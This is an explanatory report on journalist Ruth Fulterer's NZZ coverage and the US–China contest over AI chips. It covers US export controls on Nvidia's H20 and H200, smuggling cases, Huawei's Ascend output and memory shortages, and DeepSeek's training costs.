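# Ruth Fulterer's reporting for the NZZ on the US–China contest over chips and AI

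## Ruth Fulterer, the NZZ and what the chip dispute is about

Ruth Fulterer is a technology journalist at the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a Swiss daily, who writes about the IT industry and artificial intelligence. That field now includes a contest between the United States and China over the chips that AI models run on. The US government restricts which chips Nvidia, the largest designer of them, may sell to Chinese customers. The Chinese government is spending heavily so that the country can make its own. Some people who work on AI safety argue that the rivalry gives companies and governments on both sides a reason to skip precautions.

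### Fulterer and the newspaper

The Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts (HSLU) published a two-sentence profile of Fulterer for a conference in 2023. According to the profile, she had been the NZZ's editor for technology, science and mobility since January 2021 and had written "widely acclaimed articles on the IT industry", most recently on AI and ChatGPT. Conference organisers tend to flatter their guests, so the praise is weak evidence of how her articles were received, but the job title and starting date are probably right. No later source confirms that Fulterer still has the post in December 2026.

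The NZZ is a German-language newspaper published in Zurich since 1780. Its politics are liberal-conservative in the European sense, combining support for free markets with caution about the state. Some of its journalism is behind a paywall. Bueb (2026), in *Mark Dittli wird NZZ‑Chefredakteur*, reported that Mark Dittli will succeed Eric Gujer as editor-in-chief in February, a choice that surprised people who know the paper.

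Sixteen searches on Fulterer's name found the HSLU profile but no signed articles, lists of articles, interviews or podcast appearances. They also found no pages from the NZZ's website, which suggests that the problem lies more with the search results than with Fulterer's output. Fulterer may well have written at length about Nvidia or Huawei, but the searches found no view on export controls, Chinese chips or AI safety that can be attributed to Fulterer.

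Other NZZ articles cannot fill that gap, because Fulterer may not have written them. The paper's explainer of 27 January 2025 on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has four authors, none of them Fulterer. The NZZ also interviewed Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, about American limits on chip sales. Digitec, a Swiss online retailer with its own magazine, mentioned that interview without naming the interviewer.

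The limits that Parmelin discussed help show why a Zurich newspaper would follow this subject. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could go on buying AI chips freely, and China and Russia stayed under the existing bans. Everyone else got a cap on imports, which a government could try to negotiate upwards. Switzerland was in that last group, Fortune (2025) reported, along with Mexico, Poland and Israel. The administration wanted to stop China from getting the chips through third countries. Digitec expected trouble for Switzerland as a centre of research. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before the caps took effect, but Switzerland, a neutral country with no part in the dispute, had faced the prospect of a cap for four months.

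### What an AI chip does

The dispute is about a narrow class of expensive processors that do one kind of work very fast. Hardly any of the chips in everyday products matter to it. Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, told a World Economic Forum podcast that a new car has on average 1,000 semiconductors, and that a phone has separate chips for the operating system, the Wi-Fi, the audio, the camera and more.

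A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a huge collection of numbers called weights. To produce the next word, a computer turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so they can be done at the same time. An AI chip has thousands of simple arithmetic units to do this, whereas a laptop's main processor has a handful of powerful cores suited to long chains of different instructions. Nvidia first built such chips for video games, where the computer has to work out the colour of millions of pixels at once, and around 2012 researchers found that they suited neural networks just as well. In *Was Nvidia so wichtig macht*, Bergt (2026) even calls today's chatbots unthinkable without Nvidia's chips.

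Running a finished model takes a modest number of chips for each copy. Training one is another matter. In training, the computer feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict each next piece (a token, roughly a short word or part of a long one), measures the error, and then nudges every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced it. It does this for trillions of tokens. Engineers use a rule of thumb for the total:

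calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition done for each weight when the model makes a prediction. The other four come from working backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error.

According to figures Meta published in 2024, the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. The chip Meta used, Nvidia's H100, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but it manages only about 40% of that during training because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which would take a little over two months to do the same work.

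Memory is the other reason for the large numbers of chips. At two bytes per weight, the 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the model does not fit even on ten chips. Training needs several times more memory, since the computer also has to store a correction and some running averages for every weight. Engineers therefore spread the model over many chips, which work much like one enormous computer, constantly exchanging results over very fast connections.

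Memory speed also matters. When a model generates an answer for a single user, the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for every token, and it often takes longer to fetch them than to do the multiplication. Makers of AI chips therefore put high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection, right beside the processor. So a chip with fast memory can be rather slow at arithmetic and still run models well, which makes it harder to write a rule about which chips are dangerous.

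### Who makes one

No company makes an AI chip alone, and no country does either.

Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories to make them. It had more than 80% of the market for AI chips at the start of 2025, according to Fortune. Its main Chinese counterpart is the telecoms company Huawei, whose line of AI chips is called Ascend. A chip designer plans where tens of billions of microscopic switches (transistors) go and how wires connect them, and provides the software that lets programmers use the chip. The software matters a lot because researchers have written their code for Nvidia's system for well over a decade, and moving to another takes time.

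Other firms manufacture the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and SMIC, in Shanghai, makes Huawei's. The factory coats a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive layer, shines a pattern onto it, etches the pattern in, and repeats these steps for months until the transistors and their wiring are complete. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on a chip and the less electricity each one uses. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so a factory's costs depend heavily on its yield, the share of chips that work.

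The most important maker of the machines that print the patterns is ASML, in the Netherlands. It is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength lets a factory print the finest details in one pass. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell these machines to China. With older machines, a factory can achieve some of that detail by printing a layer in several passes, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply equipment for other steps, including etching. Fortune (2024) reported that American equipment had helped SMIC make the processor of a Huawei phone that Washington had not expected to see.

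Three companies make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The memory has to sit next to the processor in one package, joined to it by connections far too fine for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC also does most of this packaging for Nvidia.

Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia and AMD's 'special treatment' from Trump*, pointed out that many of the non-American firms in this chain are in countries allied to the United States. Washington has allies at nearly every chokepoint, which makes a blockade possible. But it also has to keep their support, and some of their companies earn a good deal of money in China.

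### What an export control is, and why Washington chose chips

An export control is a rule that bans companies from selling certain goods or technology abroad, or requires them to get a government licence first. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS, which can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions.

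BIS can restrict exports by product or by customer. A product control covers every item above a technical threshold, for any buyer in the listed countries. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. Customer controls work through a blacklist called the Entity List. Huawei and SMIC are both on it because the US government alleges that they have links to the Chinese military. Fortune reported in 2024 that companies may not sell either of them cutting-edge technology of American origin.

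The words "of American origin" extend the controls far beyond America. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can require a licence for a chip that a foreign company makes abroad using American software or machinery. Almost every advanced chip factory depends on some. The rule allowed Washington to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, even though Huawei had designed the chips itself and the factory was in Taiwan.

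According to an August article in Fortune (2025), Washington argued under the first Trump administration and then under Biden that it had to limit China's technological development by barring more and more sensitive products from export. Chips are a good target because so much else depends on them. *Semiconductors*, by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, connects them to several of Beijing's aims: a digital economy, exports of electric cars and solar panels, and modern weapons.

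For AI in particular, there is a more practical reason to focus on chips. A developer needs computing power, data, good methods and skilled people. Methods appear in published papers, a finished model can be sent abroad as a file in an afternoon, and people change jobs. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that officials can define, count and, with luck, trace, and only a few factories in the world can make the best ones. That makes them the obvious target for a government that wants to slow another country's AI.

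Export controls on chips have gaps. Servers can be resold in a third country, and a Chinese company can rent computing power in a foreign data centre without importing anything. Such gaps were part of the reason the US limited chip exports to Switzerland.

A more serious objection is that the controls push China to do without American suppliers. History partly supports this. Fortune reported in 2024 that the trade curbs had pushed Huawei and SMIC to look for ways to build a supply chain at home, and MERICS describes Huawei as the central force in the state's chip effort since the American sanctions of 2019. But Beijing already wanted its own chips at least five years before those sanctions. By MERICS's count, China has put more than 686 billion yuan (87.5 billion euros) into the industry since 2014 through its state-led "Big Fund", in addition to local subsidies and private money. The controls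 added urgency and a large home market of customers who could no longer count on buying the better foreign product. Supporters and opponents of the policy mainly disagree about how much that benefits China compared with the computing power it loses in the meantime.

Washington does not appear to have settled the question. Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes a government switching between bans, tariffs and licences. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China, but three months later it assured Nvidia that it could ship the H20, a weaker chip designed for that market. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell there in return for 15% of the revenue, which in Fortune's view turned the controls into something like a bargaining chip. The payment is hard to reconcile with the original argument for the controls, because it does not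 reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands. If they pose none, it is unclear why companies should need permission to sell them.

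## US export controls on Nvidia's chips

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. The US government has since tightened or loosened the rules at least seven times. No signed article by Fulterer about these controls has turned up, so there is no assessment by Fulterer to compare with later events.

### The limits of 2022 and 2023

Earlier American policy had mostly aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave up that goal and said that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The October rules came three weeks later. BIS justified them by saying that the Chinese military used advanced chips to develop weapons and speed up its planning.

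In *Industry, allies and partners face tough choices as US-China tech war escalates*, Arcesati and Hmaidi called the rules the most sweeping restrictions on technology flows to China since the Cold War. The rules covered chips and the machines and software used to make them. Washington needed other governments' help to restrict the machines, and Fischer (2023), in *Silicon Curtain*, called its campaign to get that help America's quest for allied export controls. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own restrictions in early 2023.

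The 2022 rule restricted an AI chip only if it reached two limits, one on computing speed and one on the connection through which it exchanges data with other chips. The connection limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 chip exceeded the speed limit and exactly met the connection limit. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later made much the same change to the faster H100 and called the result the H800. Both modified chips were legal and did arithmetic as fast as the originals.

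In October 2023 the administration dropped the connection limit. Hetzner (2023) reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* that Nvidia could no longer sell two key AI chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia then designed a third chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits.

### How the measure works

The 2023 rule relies on total processing performance, which is simple to calculate:

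total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Bits measure the length of the numbers the chip works with. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can usually do about 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers, because shorter numbers need less circuitry. Multiplying the speed in trillions by the length gives 1,600 in both cases, so a company cannot lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in another format.

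Nvidia's specifications give these results for the two chips at the centre of the dispute, and for the B200, a newer chip from its Blackwell generation:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 8 |

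Under the 2023 rule, any data-centre chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, which BIS would normally refuse. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their area. One starts at a score of 2,400, and another covers chips scoring 1,600 or more if their score divided by their area in square millimetres is at least 3.2. Nvidia obviously designed the H20 with these limits in mind. It scores 2,368 and measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a ratio of 2.9.

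The H200 scores more than three times the 2023 limit. In January 2026, however, BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions and the B200 meets neither. The German website Xpert.Digital says the H200 falls just short of the American thresholds, which is true only of the 2026 thresholds.

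The score also leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a finished model runs. The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20, but its memory is only 1.2 times as fast. The H20 also has faster memory than the H100, which the rule bans. A limit on total processing performance therefore slows the training of models much more than their use.

### From a halt to a 25% tariff

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all, saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia said it expected a charge of up to about $5.5 billion, as Lim (2025) reported in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, and it eventually booked $4.5 billion.

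The halt lasted three months. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang changed the president's mind by personally lobbying him, arguing that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips. On 15 July Huang announced in China that sales would resume. "I hope to get more advanced chips into China than the H20," he said, according to Asia Times. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained the new policy on television that day, saying the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that this was a strategic mistake.

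A deal in August gave the US government 15% of the revenue, but its legal basis was shaky because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On 8 December 2025 Trump authorised sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25%. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the chips travel from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff, and then go on to China. This arrangement avoids the earlier legal problem because the government may charge tariffs on imports.

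The decision surprised people who had followed the subject for years. In *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China*, Miller (2025) recalled that many long-standing China hawks had joined the administration at the start of the year and saw a chance to tighten trade policy.

Washington's stated aim changed from denying China computing power in 2022 to selling it a limited amount and taking a share of the proceeds by the end of 2025. The January 2026 rule kept some of the original aim. A US laboratory must test the chips, and for each model, Nvidia may ship to China no more than half the number it sells to American customers. Applicants must also show that the chips will not be used for military purposes, which is hard to check once they are in a Chinese data centre.

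BIS may not have examined every application very carefully. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressured staff to speed up the approvals.

### Beijing holds the chips back

At the end of July 2025, two weeks after Huang's announcement, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. The regulator later banned companies from buying the chip, according to Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with the $4.5 billion that the halt in sales had cost it.

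The H200 met similar resistance. Xpert.Digital reported that Chinese customs blocked it in January 2026, just as Washington was starting to allow its export. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes a compromise in which the Chinese government let a few important AI developers buy the chip but otherwise limited imports. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *Nvidia bleibt der Schlüssel zur KI* (Götz, 2026), an article in a German investors' magazine, reports that Beijing relaxed its limits in August.

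Some chips did arrive after that. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so 10,000 of them could train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in less than four months. But that model dates from 2024, and the leading American companies now use far larger clusters.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Xpert.Digital's estimate of the value of Chinese orders implies a price of about $37,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 65,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost some $22 billion. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion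 would buy far fewer than 600,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation products to China and had left them out of its forecast. According to the article, Huang had resigned the week before, and Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of the announcement. Kress gave no reason for halting the shipments. Beijing's import limits could explain the decision, but so could politics in Washington.

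The US government had tightened its rules a day earlier. The November rule targets computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to *Nvidia's China Exports Tighten Even as RTX Spark Prepares a Windows Offensive* (2026), an article from a German financial news service, BIS had already moved around the start of June that year to stop Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from becoming a route into China for Nvidia's most advanced chips.

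The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in a guide for clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That is equivalent to about 758 H200 chips. Meta used up to 16,000 chips of the same speed to train Llama 3.1, so the limit is low enough to prevent the training of a large model, though a customer can still rent enough chips to run one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports.

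The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. BIS said the reason was the risk that the chips would be diverted to China. The rule formally repeals most of the Biden-era regulation that would have capped Switzerland's chip imports. The Trump administration had declined to enforce that regulation since May 2025.

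The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The announcement also says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although writing such rules is BIS's job. BIS did not explain why it disclosed this.

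The reports of a tightening and of a halt concern different things. Morrison Foerster's list of the November changes does not include the H200 policy, and Nvidia can apparently still apply for licences to sell that chip in China. Washington has approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia still cannot sell its Blackwell chips there. But Nvidia is not shipping any licensed chips to China, and there is no sign yet that Huang, whom the board reinstated on 23 November, has changed that.

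### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

On 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump agreed to license H200 exports, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of illegally exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty.

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors indicted three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. They did not charge the company, and no court has yet tested the allegations. The sum roughly equals Nvidia's total licensed sales to China in the autumn quarter, though a server's price covers much more than its AI chips. If the allegation is even roughly right, smuggling is too large to ignore in estimates of China's computing power.

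For a long time Huang denied there was a problem. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, under oath, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he acknowledged the smuggling. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

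That explanation is partly fair. Nvidia sells many of its chips to firms that build them into servers and sell the servers on. But the senators asked about sales to one customer in particular, Megaspeed, a Singapore company where the woman in the affair had been an executive, and wanted to know what Nvidia had known about it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two days earlier, Huang had spent more than 11 hours answering questions from House lawmakers in private. Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). A Republican senator has demanded the letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company.

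Those letters matter more than anything said at the hearing because they could show whether officials warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. If they did and Nvidia kept selling, it can't plead ignorance. If they didn't, BIS bears much of the blame. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the controls and is working to strengthen its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

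### Whether to sell at all

Huang is the best-known advocate of selling to China, and the one with the most to gain. According to Table.Media's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), he has said that the controls cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. He also argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Chinese programmers, he says, would then write their software for Huawei's chips, and other countries might eventually do the same. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country".

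Nvidia earns revenue from chip sales to China, but that money matters less than it used to, and the company can do without it. *The Nvidia way* cites an estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year from the H200, while Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter reported this spring. The $2.4 billion it earned from licensed sales to China this autumn would be about 3% of that quarter's revenue.

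Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued in 2025 that the plan to keep China dependent on American technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Beijing's conduct since then has mostly proved Rhodium right, because Nvidia cannot make Chinese customers dependent on chips that their government keeps out of the country. But the same conduct supports part of Huang's argument. Chinese officials would hardly block hundreds of thousands of useful chips unless they also thought that buying them would hold back Huawei. Huang may well be right about how sales would affect Huawei, even though Nvidia has no way to make them.

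In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht makes a narrower case for exports that does not depend on Nvidia's interests. Leicht concedes that most reasonable observers oppose selling even the H20, but thinks they are too quick to attribute the policy to Nvidia's influence. The argument is about exporting the capacity to run models, which makes some sense for the H20, with its fast memory and slow arithmetic. It is much harder to apply to the H200, which is good at both.

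Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, made the military case for export controls at the hearing, saying she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States. Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's armed forces would not build on American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. That argument is reasonable for weapons that need a steady supply of parts, but weaker for AI models. An army could use a model that a private company had trained on Nvidia chips, and the model would keep working if the supply stopped. Neither Warren nor Huang offered much public evidence of how far the Chinese military relies on such chips.

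EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest here too. The argument about the American lead is stronger than the military one because it doesn't depend on guessing who will use the chips. Computing power is useful to any developer, and every chip China imports adds to its supply. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that China faces a large shortfall, and he disputed Huang's claim that it is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. If McGuire is right, the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would be a very large addition, at more than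 37 times the number of chips Meta used for Llama 3.1.

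## China's own chips and the DeepSeek dispute

How much a stockpile of H200s would matter depends on what chips China can make itself. There is no article signed by Fulterer to draw on here, so the closest thing to an NZZ view is the paper's January 2025 explainer on DeepSeek. It ends with a judgment on the export controls, which can now be checked against nearly two years of further evidence.

### SMIC and the missing machines

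Chinese companies already have about 30% of the world market for older types of chips, which are used in cars and industrial equipment, according to a Rhodium Group estimate cited in DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026). The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had record revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025.

AI chips are much harder to make. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with what the industry calls a 7-nanometre process. Such numbers are now little more than names for generations of technology, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. The research group Epoch AI puts N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million in the same space. TSMC had its first 7-nanometre process in 2018, and MERICS puts SMIC roughly five years behind.

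The main reason is that SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, though many of the older machines it uses instead also come from ASML. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, noted that ASML could still ship one model capable of 7-nanometre work to China, even to some SMIC factories. ASML's chief executive has said the ban on the newest machines will leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. He may be right, but he has a commercial reason to tell governments that the existing ban is enough.

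In September 2025 SMIC began testing a machine from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng that could eventually replace ASML's older models. Epoch AI doesn't expect a Chinese version of ASML's most advanced type until after 2030, and thinks that until then SMIC will get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process.

Older machines also affect how Huawei designs its chips. A rough formula for yield is:

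share of working dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a large AI chip may combine two or more. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. For its successor, the Ascend 950, Huawei cut the die size to about 400 square millimetres. If SMIC's wafers had one fatal defect in every four square centimetres, a rate chosen purely for illustration, 19% of the larger dies would work and 37% of the smaller ones. SMIC would then get nearly twice as much usable silicon from each wafer, but the resulting chip would have less room for arithmetic circuits.

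Money is less of a problem. By MERICS's figures, the second phase of the state's Big Fund raised 25.6 billion euros in 2019 and the third raised 44.3 billion in May 2024, together most of the 87.5 billion that the fund has put into the industry since 2014. According to MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, Beijing reserves its heaviest support in AI for chips and leaves much of the software to big technology companies. But China can't use subsidies to buy machines that nobody is allowed to sell it. Tim Rühlig of the EU Institute for Security Studies told DW that China faces a "brick wall" and may need "a decade or so" to catch up.

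### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 8,000. That is half the score of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, but more than three times that of the H20, the chip Washington debated for much of 2025. Huawei cannot yet supply enough chips to its Chinese customers.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 in one rack. This takes a lot of electricity, but China has plenty. DW cites a forecast that the country will have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030.

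Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Measured by processing performance, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6%. By the same measure, the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year.

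Chip counts and die counts are easy to confuse. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would be enough for only 800,000 chips.

The earlier Ascend chips were not entirely Chinese either. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls, according to Patel and colleagues, and relied on them through 2024 and 2025. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. SMIC has since expanded enough to supply the dies itself, which leaves memory as the main constraint.

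### Two million stacks of memory

The most advanced Chinese maker of memory chips is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that it would produce about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. A 910C needs eight:

2,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip = 250,000 chips

Patel and colleagues gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000 chips, although 300,000 would require 2.4 million memory stacks. They also expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory by the end of 2025. Samsung had shipped seven million stacks to China in the month between the US announcing controls on this memory, in December 2024, and enforcing them. Altogether China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Once these ran out, they thought, Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026.

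No count of CXMT's actual output has turned up, but reports on the company mostly describe delays. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* said that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, a more recent generation of the memory, and planned to start mass production in 2026. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that technical barriers were holding up mass production. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later cited a Korean report that the memory was still in testing and unlikely to be ready within the year.

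Epoch AI estimates from its model that CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, will make enough memory in 2026 for about 240,000 chips. Like the older forecast, this is only an estimate, and it is for a different chip with a different amount of memory, so it does not confirm that forecast even though the two seem to agree.

The forecast for Huawei's total output has held up worse. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is five times as high, and it breaks down like this:

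| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung stacks and stacks smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Half of the total comes from a chip that Huawei seems to have designed around the shortage. When a language model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it many times. Fast memory matters only afterwards, when the model writes its answer token by token and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each one. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading prompts, where slow memory does little harm, and the 950DT for writing answers. If each chip held 100 gigabytes of weights and served a single user,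 the 950PR's memory could deliver all the weights 16 times a second and the 950DT's 40 times, which limits how fast each chip can write.

Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for running leading models at scale. Huawei addresses this by using slower memory for only half of the job. That is clever, but a company still needs enough of the other chip, which finishes the answers.

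Other Chinese designers face the same shortage. Cambricon, the best known of them, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, reaching that target depends on how much capacity SMIC can spare and on a memory market that South Korean companies dominate.

Epoch AI expects the supply of Chinese memory to improve considerably by 2028. Nvidia's chips should also have improved by then, and Huawei's weaker chips would become a bigger handicap than memory. If Huawei had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggled memory amounting to ten times the Chinese supply would raise it to only about 11%. Huawei's main hope for later is to stack layers of transistors, which it plans to do in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip in 2028.

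### DeepSeek's cheap model

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. A week later, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. The NZZ explainer *Ist Deepseek besser als Chat-GPT?* (Da Silva, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) judged R1 a match for OpenAI's o1 at about 5% of the price, but warned that the test results still needed independent checking. Anyone could download and adapt the model. In another NZZ article, *Offene KI an der Weltspitze*, Weber (2025) argued that this openness revealed a deeper conflict than the one between the US and China.

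The figure that made DeepSeek famous was $5.6 million. It belongs to V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, and it comes from a simple multiplication:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek said it used about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, with which the training would take 58 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that the $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run. It excludes the hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of running the model for users. DeepSeek had been open about this, but most of the people who called $5.6 million the price of a ChatGPT rival had not read DeepSeek's paper.

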